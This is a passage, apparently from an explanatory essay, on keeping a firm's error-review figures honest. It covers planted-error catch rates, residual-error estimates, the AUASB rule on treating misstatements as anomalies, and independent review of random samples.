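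Publishing the figures together makes this harder. Reviewers who rush to raise count coverage will miss more planted errors, so q will fall. If the firm lowers p to make the residual loss look smaller, the random sample may contain too many errors to fit the new estimate. These checks work only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the firm samples honestly.

An unwelcome error in the sample is especially tempting to dismiss as a one-off. AUASB allows auditors to treat a misstatement as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. A firm could adopt the same rule and list every error it excludes. It could also give the random sample to independent reviewers, as Medicare does, since the staff who run the targeted reviews have the most to lose from a bad result.
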